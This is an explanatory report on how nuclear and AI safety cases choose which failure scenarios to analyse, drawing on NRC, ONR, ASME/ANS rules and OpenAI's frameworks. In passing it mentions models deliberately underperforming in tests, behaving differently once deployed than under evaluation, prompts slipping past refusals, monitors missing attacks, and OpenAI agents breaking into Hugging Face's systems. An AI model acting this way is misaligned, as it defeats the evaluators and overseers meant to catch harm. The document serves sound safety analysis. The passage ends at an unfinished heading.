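# How safety cases for AI systems decide which failure scenarios to analyse

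## What is a safety case, and why must it leave some scenarios out?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways, petrochemical sites and military equipment, usually before a large decision such as whether to license a plant or buy a weapon. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before that, firms mostly showed that a system was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s shook confidence in that approach, because following the rules gave firms little reason to look for dangers that the rules did not mention.

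Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been trying to adapt the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Usually, the developer writes the case, a reviewer (ideally an independent one) examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. The burden of proof lies with the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. As Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, though most practitioners believe they do. Critics worry that safety cases give false assurance, because they are hard to write well and their flaws are hard to spot.

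### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. The arguments break that down into smaller claims which, if all true, show that the system is safe enough. The evidence is the test results, expert judgements and records that support the smaller claims. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds.

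They sketch a safety case for a model with a trillion parameters that is open to anyone with a free online account. An AI assistant watches the traffic and flags suspected misuse to staff. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. To show this, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, sets a red line for each and shows that the model stays short of every line.

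In such a case, a developer might claim that the model cannot give an untrained person the help they would need to make a biological weapon. To support this, the developer could offer a record of how experts chose the red line, the model's scores on relevant tests, a report from outside red-teamers (people who try to make the model do harm), and a forecast of how much more capable the model might become after release. Buhl and colleagues give this as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be good enough for a real system.

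A reviewer then has to check whether the evidence supports each smaller claim and whether the smaller claims together imply the objective. The choice of failure scenarios matters most to the second check. If a developer tests a model for five dangerous capabilities, and the model passes all five tests but causes harm in a sixth way, then every smaller claim is true but the conclusion is false. Feakins and colleagues point to a related gap in a published sketch by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models. In the sketch, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

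### From hazard to end state

Four terms from safety engineering help define a "way of failing". A hazard is a standing source of possible harm, such as the radioactive fuel in a reactor or a model's skill at finding flaws in other people's software. An initiating event is a disturbance that can start a chain of failures leading to harm. A scenario consists of an initiating event and the successes and failures of safeguards that follow it. It finishes in an end state, which is the good or bad condition at which the analyst stops following the scenario.

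Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear reactor off from the electricity grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, so the cooling pumps still need power. The fuel stays cool and intact if the diesel generators start and keep running, but the core is damaged if they fail and nobody restores power in time. These are two scenarios with the same initiating event. An AI scenario might begin when an agent (a model that acts through software tools) finds an unguarded network connection during a test. A monitor may flag this or miss it, and the person on call may or may not halt the run. The end state is either a stopped agent or a break-in on somebody else's server.

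Writers on AI use these words more loosely. In their case study, Feakins and colleagues treat a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a "hazardous event". They do the same with deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. In reactor terms, both look more like hazards, since either could be present for months before anything happened. An analyst who has named only the hazard still has to work out what would trigger it and which safeguards would then have to fail.

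That second step can produce too many sequences to analyse one by one. If a system has 20 initiating events and 10 safeguards, and each safeguard either works or fails, then each event can lead to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of working and failed safeguards, which makes 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 sequences in all. An analyst who spent an hour on each would need about ten working years. An eleventh safeguard would double the total. If each of the original ten could also partly work, as when a monitor raises the alarm too late, the total would be 20 × 3¹⁰, or about 1.2 million.

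Analysts can reduce this number considerably, because many combinations make no difference (if the first generator carries the load, it hardly matters whether the spare would have started) and similar sequences can share one analysis. But the count leaves out the order and timing of failures, and it is accurate only if the list of 20 initiating events is complete. Completeness is hard to assume for a general-purpose AI model, because millions of people can use it in ways its developer never considered. Buhl and colleagues conclude that assessing every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible.

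So some scenarios will go unexamined, and they must be unlikely in total, not just individually. Under the limit of 10⁻⁷ per year in the example above, 20,000 unexamined scenarios would have to average less than 5 × 10⁻¹² per year each, even if all other scenarios contributed nothing.

### Scope and screening

A scenario can drop out of a safety case in two ways, and they call for different questions from a reviewer.

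The scope of a safety case is the system, uses, harms and period that it claims to cover. Buhl and colleagues want a developer to specify the system, how people will get access to it, and which later changes the case already allows for and which would require a new one. They also want the developer to state any further limits, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard resists attack, or an excluded use like medical diagnosis. Screening means dropping a scenario within that scope from detailed analysis because it meets a stated rule, for instance that it is too rare or too mild to matter.

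OpenAI has published policies that give an example of each. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It applies to models in internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when oversight mechanisms are circumvented. Under that wording, the framework would not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to help design a pathogen. The scenario would be excluded because it is outside the framework's scope, without anyone having to judge how probable it is.

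OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides an example of screening. It introduced five criteria for the capabilities that the company tracks most closely: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI considered nuclear and radiological capabilities and concluded that they could pose risks of severe harm but did not yet meet the criteria. It therefore placed them in a research category, for which it was still working on threat models and tests, instead of giving them the full treatment that biological and cyber capabilities receive. The criteria may change, since The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

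Both documents are company-wide policies, whereas a safety case concerns one system. But a safety case built on such a policy also omits whatever the policy omits.

A reviewer can check whether a screening rule is sound and whether the developer applied it correctly. For a limit on scope, the reviewer has to judge whether people will stay within it. A developer can declare medical diagnosis out of scope, but patients will still type in their symptoms, and Buhl and colleagues note that the safety case may have to explain how the developer will prevent such use. They also expect that developers may have to make narrower cases, for single applications instead of general release. Narrower cases are easier to support but cover less of what people do with the model.

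### A fixed list or a sum of risks

Reactor engineers have two broad ways of using scenarios to judge whether a plant is safe. In deterministic analysis, the designer takes a fixed list of design-basis events, such as the break of a large coolant pipe, and shows under cautious assumptions that the plant would withstand each one. The plant either passes or fails each event, and an outsider can check the work fairly easily. But a plant can pass every event on the list and still be vulnerable to one that isn't on it, or to a combination of failures that the assumptions did not allow for.

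Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts from as many scenarios as the analysts can manage, estimates how often each would occur, and adds up the results. For a reactor, the usual total is the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year:

core damage frequency = sum, over all scenarios that end in core damage, of (frequency of the initiating event) × (probability that the safeguards then fail in that way)

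As an invented example, suppose a plant loses grid power once in ten years, its generators fail once in every 1,000 times they are needed, and its crew fails to restore power in time once in 100 attempts. If these failures are independent, the scenario in which all three happen has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per year. Analysts calculate the frequencies of the other scenarios in the same way and add them up. The results can show that a series of small failures matters more than the dramatic accident everybody had in mind. But the sum leaves out any scenario nobody thought of, which amounts to treating its frequency as zero, and the total is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. Nuclear reactor regulators use both methods, with numerical cut-offs for what analysts may leave out.

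The AI example from Buhl and colleagues seems to combine a probabilistic objective, a limit on the yearly chance of mass death, with a deterministic form of argument, a fixed list of red lines that the model must not cross. None of the evidence in the example estimates how often anything would happen, so the step from "the model passed these tests" to "the risk is below 10⁻⁷ per year" rests on judgement. Buhl and colleagues see this as an early stage, in which developers use stand-ins for risk such as capability thresholds, and they hope for more direct measurements later.

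### What each kind of AI argument has to rule out

Buhl and colleagues take a set of standard arguments for AI systems from earlier work by Clymer and colleagues. Each argument makes a different group of scenarios critical.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause serious harm. If that is true, the developer can leave out whole groups of scenarios, because it no longer matters who gets access to the model or which safeguard fails. The developer must then rule out scenarios in which the model is more capable than it looked. The testers may not have drawn out its full ability, users may add better tools or further training after release, or the model may deliberately underperform in the test. To allow for later improvements, the example case builds in a margin that includes a year's worth of better prompting and supporting software, and it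 requires a new case once that margin is used up. An inability argument also does little to rule out harms that need no dangerous capability, such as those from an ordinary malfunction in a hospital.

In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system is capable of causing harm but claims that safeguards will prevent it. The developer must then analyse the branches in which safeguards fail: a user's prompts get past the model's refusals, a monitor misses an attack, the response comes too late, or one weakness defeats several layers at once. This argument is the closest to reactor practice, and the example of the 20,480 sequences applies to it in full.

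A trustworthiness argument holds that the model could cause harm but reliably will not. The scenarios to exclude are those in which it behaves well under test and differently in use. Apollo Research, a firm that studies deception in AI models, has agreed to examine claims of this sort at OpenAI, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a newsletter post of November 2026. The claims are that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring such behaviour out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The last of these is really a control claim, which suggests how far the arguments lean on one another in practice. (Buhl and colleagues list a further type, deference, in which other AI systems vouch for the model. It moves the question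 to whether those systems deserve trust.)

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that models were incapable of causing harm. They thought this argument would eventually fail because models would cross the red lines. In 2024, they found no well-established methods for making the other arguments.

### Where AI safety cases stood in late 2026

The term had by then entered company policy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has made them a research programme and published sketches and templates. Feakins and colleagues doubt that AI safety cases keep much of the original method. They argue that in established practice, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired, so that the search for hazards shapes the design. People making safety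 cases for AI have tended to start with a finished model and check whether tests find anything bad. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is fit to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence for its safety. A team that starts looking for hazards once the model is finished will tend to list the failure scenarios that it has tests for.

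OpenAI turned to the earlier stages after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this documentation would rise to the level of a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". The guidelines leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently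 Aligned*, was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. It says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to release. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described the rigour of aviation and nuclear power as a goal still to be reached, and it seems unlikely that it had closed the gap by November. It had also just signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Transluce, will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests to find out what they miss.

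## How do reactor safety cases choose which accidents to analyse?

Early reactor designers chose accidents by imagining them. Edward Teller, the physicist who chaired the US government's reactor safeguards committee from 1947 to 1949, recalled that the committee asked each planner to imagine the worst possible accident and design equipment to prevent it. If the committee members could then think of a worse accident that was plausible, they judged the planner's analysis inadequate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts this history in *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (NRC, 2026), a guide for reactor designers.

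The accidents chosen depended on who was choosing them. In 1959 Clifford Beck, a regulator, wrote that nobody could define a "credible accident" objectively and that trying to do so brought "some sense of futility and frustration", though he also thought that searching for accidents made plants safer. His agency published a list of example accidents in 1966. A standard review plan followed in 1975 for light-water reactors, the common type cooled by ordinary water.

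The lists made reviews quicker and more uniform. But people working from a list tend to check which items apply to their plant, and they can forget to look for accidents the list omits. They may also carry over assumptions from older designs. The NRC's advisory committee of outside experts warned in 2019 that designers who have eliminated the worst accidents of the previous generation tend to believe that the new design is perfect. In its guidance, the NRC now recommends that designers start with a "blank sheet of paper" and consult the existing lists only after making their own. The guidance is voluntary, and designers can use another method if it has a sound basis.

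### Searching for initiating events

The NRC recommends a team of at least three people, with knowledge of the plant's design, operation and physics. The team first lists every source of radioactive material, including the core, spent fuel and waste, and every state the plant can be in. A reactor shut down for refuelling can still have an accident, and its fuel may be in a different place. The team leaves out toxic chemicals unless they could mix with radioactive material or affect the plant's response to an accident.

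For each source, the team works out which barriers hold the material in, which safety functions protect those barriers, and how much equipment each function needs. Cooling might need one pump out of two. The team also agrees which end states count as safe and which as a release.

Analysts can then search for initiating events inductively or deductively. In an inductive search, they suppose that a component fails and work out what would happen next, which is a good way to find the consequences of a single fault, such as a stuck valve. In a deductive search, they start from an unwanted outcome, such as a loss of cooling, and work back to the failures that could produce it. This is a better way to find two faults that look harmless separately but cause trouble together. The NRC considers a combination of the two methods effective, especially for new designs with little operating history.

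The most common inductive method, failure modes and effects analysis, has two weaknesses that also matter for AI. Analysts consider one failure at a time, so they have trouble spotting a single cause that disables several components. They have also mostly used the method on hardware. The NRC cites a 2013 report by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, which found no clear agreement among companies and regulators on what a "software failure" is.

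The team also has to consider maintenance mistakes, earthquakes, accidents at a neighbouring factory, and events that strike several reactors on a site at once. An earthquake can start a fire or burst a pipe inside the plant, so the team has to analyse those secondary events too.

### Grouping and bounding

Analysts then group initiating events that make similar demands on the plant. Suppose a reactor can lose its normal supply of cooling water in three ways: a pump trips about once in 10 years, somebody closes the wrong valve once in 20 years, and a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. All three require the same backup pumps, so one analysis can cover them.

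To keep that analysis cautious, the analyst adds up the frequencies and assumes the worst consequence in the group. The group has a frequency of 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.001 = 0.151 a year, and the analyst treats every event as a broken pipe, which exaggerates the frequency of broken pipes by a factor of 151. The analyst can stop there if the plant still looks safe, or otherwise split the group and study the pipe break separately, with its own frequency.

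A severe case that stands for a whole group of accidents is called a bounding case, and the study of it is a bounding analysis. The NRC allows designers to combine several initiating events, or to exaggerate their consequences, to make a case that covers the whole group. Sometimes one case is not enough, because no single accident is worst in every respect. A large break in a reactor's cooling system empties it quickly, but the pressure also falls quickly, so pumps that work only at low pressure can refill it. With a small break, the water drains more slowly, but the pressure may stay too high for those pumps. A designer who analysed only the large break could miss this problem. The NRC therefore asks that the bounding cases cover the greatest challenges "individually or collectively".

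Grouping scenarios loses detail but keeps all of them in the analysis. The NRC recommends that designers assign every scenario they have worked out to a category and eliminate none. Screening belongs to the earlier stage, when designers are still deciding which initiating events to follow up.

### The numerical cut-offs

The NRC recommends that screening have a technical basis that allows for uncertainty about the design and its operation, but it leaves numerical cut-offs to other documents. The main American one is the *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (ASME/ANS, 2024), which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society reissued that year. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has its own cut-offs in *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (ONR, 2014), which it revised in 2020. Designers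 of reactors not cooled by ordinary water can use NEI 18-04, guidance that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, issued in 2019 and the NRC later endorsed.

The table gives the main rules. A figure with "about" in front of it is the one engineers usually quote for that rule.

| Rule | Quantity that the analyst compares | Cut-off | Treatment below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASME/ANS, initiating events | Frequency of the event | About 10⁻⁷ a year, or about 10⁻⁶ if at least two further independent trains must fail before core damage | Out of the PRA, except for events that bypass the containment |
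| ASME/ANS, external hazards | Core damage frequency from the hazard | 10⁻⁶ a year | Out of the PRA |
| ASME/ANS, external hazards, alternative test | Frequency of the hazard, and chance of core damage if it happens | 10⁻⁵ a year and 0.1 | Out of the PRA |
| ONR, plant faults and man-made hazards | Frequency of the initiating event | About 10⁻⁵ a year | Out of the design basis, but still open to other analysis |
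| ONR, natural hazards | Frequency of a hazard at least this severe | 10⁻⁴ a year | Out of the design basis, but still open to other analysis |
| NEI 18-04 | Frequency of the whole scenario | About 5 × 10⁻⁷ per plant-year | Out of the licensing events, but still in the PRA |

A train is a complete set of equipment that can perform a safety function by itself. The allowance for two further trains makes sense because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose an event happens at 10⁻⁶ a year and each of two trains fails once in 100 demands. If the trains fail independently, the event leads to core damage at 10⁻⁶ × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻¹⁰ a year. That is far less than the contribution of an event at 10⁻⁷ a year that leads directly to core damage. If one fault can disable both trains, however, the core damage frequency could be close to 10⁻⁸ a year. A separate exemption in the standard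 covers events that develop slowly enough for staff to correct them in time.

The figures for external hazards come from *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. The paper traces the cut-off of 10⁻⁶ to an overall limit of 10⁻⁴ a year, the highest core damage frequency at which US plants can use risk estimates to justify voluntary changes. A hazard below the cut-off adds less than 1% of that limit. The alternative test gives the same cut-off, since 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶.

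The British cut-offs are much higher than the American ones because they serve a different purpose. ONR's cut-offs determine which events belong in the design basis, and an event outside it can still appear in the PRA or in an analysis of severe accidents. American analysts use their cut-offs to screen events out of the PRA. Those events get no further detailed analysis in the PRA, so the cut-offs need to be much lower.

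For natural hazards, the British cut-off also determines how severe an event the plant must withstand. The designer cautiously estimates the size of flood or earthquake that is exceeded with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, and then designs the plant to survive it (Frazer-Nash Consultancy, 2020). Larger floods fall outside the design basis, but the designer cannot exclude flooding altogether, because floods vary in size. These numbers may change, since ONR has put a new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (ONR, 2026), out for consultation.

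NEI 18-04 sorts whole scenarios into three bands by frequency. Anticipated operational occurrences are usually those above 10⁻² per plant-year, design-basis events those from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², and beyond-design-basis events those from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁴. A scenario can be much rarer than its initiating event if several safeguards also have to fail. For example, a plant might lose grid power every 10 years, but a scenario that begins with that loss could still fall below 5 × 10⁻⁷, the bottom of the lowest band. A British designer would keep the loss of grid power in the design basis because the British approach uses the frequency of the initiating event.

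### The new American rule

In 2026 the NRC added a third way to license a reactor, called Part 53. The final rule that created it, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April. Companies can choose Part 53 for any type of commercial plant, including light-water reactors.

Part 53 has categories much like those of NEI 18-04, but it defines them in words, without frequencies. According to *§ 53.020 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, operators can expect an "anticipated" scenario at least once in a plant's life. They would not expect an "unlikely" scenario, which is "infrequent rather than rare". A "very unlikely" scenario is rare. Part 53 also sets no fixed limit on the total risk that a plant may pose. Under the eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other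 than design-basis accidents*, the applicant must use comprehensive risk metrics and meet objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a think tank's study of the proposed rule, pointed out that the NRC had long used such metrics to inform its decisions without formally requiring them. Under Part 53 an applicant has to propose a metric as well as meet it, so a reviewer must judge whether the metric is a good one before checking the plant's score. For instance, a company that picked core damage frequency for a reactor whose fuel is already liquid would have to explain what "core damage" meant.

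The rule keeps a deterministic part too. eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* obliges the applicant to use a PRA or another systematic evaluation to help select the events, and then to analyse one group of them, the design-basis accidents, on fixed cautious assumptions. In that analysis the designer can count only on equipment with the highest safety classification and on human actions that meet the rule's staffing and training requirements. The designer follows each accident until the plant reaches a safe stable state. (Under the older licensing rules, designers also assume that one safety component fails independently of the accident.)

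So American designers use probability to help choose which accidents to analyse, but rely on it much less when they test the plant against the design-basis accidents. The pessimistic assumptions in those tests give some protection against errors in the frequency estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and finds that all of them combine deterministic guarantees with probabilistic assessment.

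### When consequence overrides frequency

A frequency cut-off is harder to justify for reactors because rare accidents can be much worse than common ones. The containment, a strong building around the reactor, normally holds in most of the radioactive material even if the core melts. But some pipes run from the reactor through the containment wall to equipment outside. If a valve fails and high-pressure coolant bursts such a pipe, the core can lose its water and radioactive material can escape through the pipe.

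A flat frequency cut-off can exclude the accident that carries more risk. In an invented example, one accident happens at 10⁻⁶ a year and releases one unit of radioactive material, because the containment holds. Another bypasses the containment, happens at 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year and releases 1,000 units. The expected release is 10⁻⁶ units a year from the first and 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the second, so the second carries 50 times the risk, but a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ a year would keep the first and drop the second. This is why the ASME/ANS rule keeps bypass events in, and why American PRAs report a large early release frequency alongside the core damage frequency, which counts each accident as core damage however much it releases.

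The NRC makes a similar exception when its inspectors find a fault at an operating plant. They first sort findings by their effect on core damage frequency. The NRC's inspection manual then requires certain findings to be assessed for their effect on large early releases as well. At boiling-water reactors with either of two older types of containment, these include findings related to accidents in which a connected low-pressure system bursts or the reactor fails to shut down.

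Engineers also worry about cliff edges, where an event slightly rarer than the cut-off does far more damage than one slightly more common. Suppose a plant has a flood wall five metres high and the 10,000-year flood reaches 4.9 metres. That flood would do almost no damage, but a flood of 5.1 metres, which may be only slightly rarer, would pour over the wall and submerge the backup generators, possibly causing a meltdown. A tsunami higher than the design allowed for did much the same at Fukushima in 2011. Estimates of rare floods can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the designer cannot be sure on which side of the cut-off the 5.1-metre flood lies.

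Analysts look for cliff edges by raising a hazard somewhat beyond the design level and checking whether the consequences grow gradually or jump. Designers using NEI 18-04 keep scenarios below 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their PRA partly so that they can look for such jumps. ONR (2022), a guide to design basis analysis, has a section on applying deterministic analysis outside the design-basis region. Fixing a cliff edge often costs little compared with the accident. For example, the owner might move the generators uphill or seal a door.

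### How small risks add up

Suppose analysts drop 500 initiating events, each with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year. If every one of them led to core damage, together they would add 500 × 10⁻⁷ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the core damage frequency, half of a goal of 10⁻⁴. If each led to core damage only once in 1,000 times, they would add 5 × 10⁻⁸, which hardly matters. Analysts can't tell from the events' frequencies alone which figure is closer to the truth. They also need at least a rough idea of what would follow each event, which is the work the cut-off was meant to avoid.

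One answer is to limit the total contribution of the omitted events, as with the 20,000 unexamined scenarios earlier. If the limit were 1% of the goal, each of the 500 events could contribute 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year on average, so some events below a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ would still need a closer look.

An analyst can also bring a scenario below a cut-off by dividing it into pieces. For example, if a long pipe has a break frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, it is well above a cut-off of 10⁻⁷. But if the analyst divides the pipe into 40 equal sections and treats a break in each as a separate event, each event has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁸ and falls below the cut-off. This can happen unintentionally, because more detailed models divide the plant into smaller pieces. The analyst can prevent it by grouping the 40 breaks before screening, since they all require the same response from the plant, and comparing their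 total frequency with the cut-off.

Analysts can split the risk of an accident by time as well as by place. A plant might have one of its backup pumps out for repair for only nine hours a year, so the chance of an accident during those hours is about a thousandth of the chance over the whole year. Each short period may seem negligible when analysed separately, even if the plant spends much of the year in one such state or another. ONR calls arguments based on these short periods "time at risk" arguments, and devotes an appendix of its guide to them and to permitted maintenance states.

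Fiely and colleagues' estimate of the risk from meteorites shows how small risks can add up. They sorted meteorites into 17 size classes and estimated how often one from each class would land near enough to wreck a given plant. Sixteen classes came out below 10⁻⁸ a year, and the other, for meteorites 25 to 50 metres across, came out at 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. The paper gives a total of 6.15 × 10⁻⁸, though its rows add up to about 6.6 × 10⁻⁸. Each of the 16 classes would pass a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, but together they come to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. If they had split the 25-to-50-metre class into four classes of equal frequency, every class in the table would have passed.

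The same problem appears inside the computer model. A PRA can generate millions of combinations of failures, so analysts set a truncation limit, a frequency below which the software discards a combination. To check that the discarded combinations do not matter, they lower the limit tenfold at a time and see how much the total core damage frequency changes. In an invented example, a limit of 10⁻⁹ a year gives a total of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻¹⁰ gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, and 10⁻¹¹ gives 2.38 × 10⁻⁶. The first step raised the total by 15% and the second by about 3.5%. Analysts commonly stop when a step changes the total by less than 5%. Meeting this test is good evidence that the combinations discarded by the software add little to the total, but it is not evidence about initiating events that the analysts screened out beforehand.

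### Safer plants and lower cut-offs

A fixed cut-off works less well as plants become safer. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor has an estimated core damage frequency of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year from events inside the plant, excluding fires and floods. If analysts kept the cut-off of 10⁻⁶, they could drop an external hazard that posed more than twice the risk of all those internal events combined. The plant might still meet its overall goal, but its published risk estimate would be far too low, and engineers use that estimate to decide which equipment deserves the most attention.

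The NRC therefore expects analysts to adjust the cut-off to the plant's own baseline risk. Fiely and colleagues take this to mean a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ for a plant with a baseline of 10⁻⁶, which is a hundredth of the usual cut-off. They object that the rule makes safer plants harder to analyse, even though the external hazards are the same.

Their strongest evidence is that observational records are too short to estimate very low frequencies. To estimate the frequency of a solar storm larger than any on record, they used the 400 years in which astronomers had observed no such storm. A standard statistical method treats zero events as half an event, which gives 0.5 / 400 = 1.25 × 10⁻³ a year. With no events observed, the estimate depends only on the length of the record, and an estimate of 10⁻⁷ a year would require a record of five million years. For frequencies too low to estimate this way, analysts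 have to rely on physical models of the hazard, which have their own uncertainties.

The analysis of solar storms depends more on the plant's safeguards. Fiely and colleagues assume that the safeguards fail about once in a million times or less after the largest storms, so these storms contribute about 10⁻⁹ a year. Moderate storms are more frequent and contribute on the order of 10⁻⁸ a year, which is at the cut-off, so the two together can exceed it.

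Fiely and colleagues suggest several solutions. Analysts could set the cut-off at 1% of the risk from all hazards, including fires and earthquakes. For the AP1000, this would double the cut-off to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, but the meteorite estimate would still exceed it. Analysts could instead exclude any hazard that no reactor design could survive, because studying it would not help designers improve the reactor. Fiely and colleagues also propose excluding events that devastate a whole region or the planet, such as the impact of a meteorite more than 1.5 kilometres across, because a damaged reactor would add little to the harm.

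The last proposal is persuasive for a giant meteorite. It seems weaker for a volcano, which Fiely and colleagues would treat the same way if the plant stood within 60 miles of a super-eruption. A volcano may give weeks of warning, so people could leave the area while the reactor stayed behind. The harm from a reactor accident would then depend on where the wind carried the radioactive material and who lived there. The proposals also come from a manufacturer that would have less work to do if regulators accepted them. Its engineers acknowledge that any solution will need input from the NRC and others in the industry.

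### Checking the omissions

Once designers have their own list of accidents, the NRC asks them to compare it with the lists for similar plants and to justify every difference. The designers also check the list against operating experience to make sure it includes any relevant event that has already happened. Reviewers who did not do the original work then examine the search and its results. The designers must record a reason for each initiating event they screen out, so that a reviewer can challenge one omission without repeating the whole analysis.

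These checks work best for familiar designs such as light-water reactors, which have decades of records and a standard list to compare against. The NRC has never written a standard review plan for other types, partly because they differ so much from one another, and it did a separate review for each of the few it licensed. Designers of new types have less to compare against, although omissions are most likely in new designs.

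The NRC also wants designers to revisit the list as the design matures and throughout the life of the plant. Under eCFR's analysis requirements for Part 53, the owner must update the risk evaluation at least every five years to account for modifications, new procedures and the plant's actual performance. If a pump fails more often than its manufacturer predicted, the owner may have to analyse an event that was left out as too rare when the plant opened.

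## How do AI developers and laws choose scenarios now?

AI developers mostly start by choosing a few kinds of dangerous capability and work out scenarios only for those, whereas a reactor designer lists initiating events and then estimates how often each would happen. METR, a research group that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Every policy METR studied for the first version, in 2024, used capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which a company promises stronger safeguards.

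Companies therefore do much of their screening when they choose which categories to track. If a company does not track a category, its policy does not require anyone to consider how likely the scenarios in it are.

### OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the five criteria by which the company chooses which capabilities to track.

| Criterion | What the risk must satisfy | What it tends to drop |
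|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Harms whose path nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm | Harms that depend on secret knowledge or on a whole society's reaction |
| Severe | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Serious accidents on a smaller scale |
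| Net new | Nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost, with existing tools (for example those of 2021) and no frontier AI | Harms that are already within easy reach |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or cannot prevent it once it has begun | Slow harms that people could still correct |

A capability is listed only if its risk meets all five criteria. OpenAI changed several categories when it adopted them in April 2025.

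OpenAI removed persuasion, previously a tracked category, from the framework. It said that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, without specifying which one they failed, and that many of them needed societal solutions. It kept its ban on using its products to manipulate political views and continued to investigate influence operations. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue, or under its general rules on use. The newsletter post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* found only one technical explanation, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. It objected that persuasion could be hard to undo because it had persuaded people not to undo it.

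OpenAI also split up a category called model autonomy. It kept tracking self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research. It moved two related abilities into the research category: acting for long periods without direction, and surviving independently of its developer. It did so because it considered their threat models (accounts of who or what could cause the harm, and how) too immature.

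OpenAI first chooses which categories to track. Once a model crosses a threshold in one of them, the company compiles a safeguards report that lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, matches each to particular safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. This report is the part of the framework most like a reactor designer's list of scenarios.

OpenAI considers separate safeguards against malicious users, who exploit the model, and misaligned models, which cause harm by themselves. Its framework offers no matching set of safeguards for accidents in which an honest user relies on a mistaken answer. For example, an engineer might ask a model to check the control software of a chemical plant, and the model might overlook a fault. This case involves no attacker to block or hidden aim to detect. The framework does leave room for such accidents, since it calls malice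 and misalignment "two of the main ways" in which risks come about.

### How the law brought manipulation back

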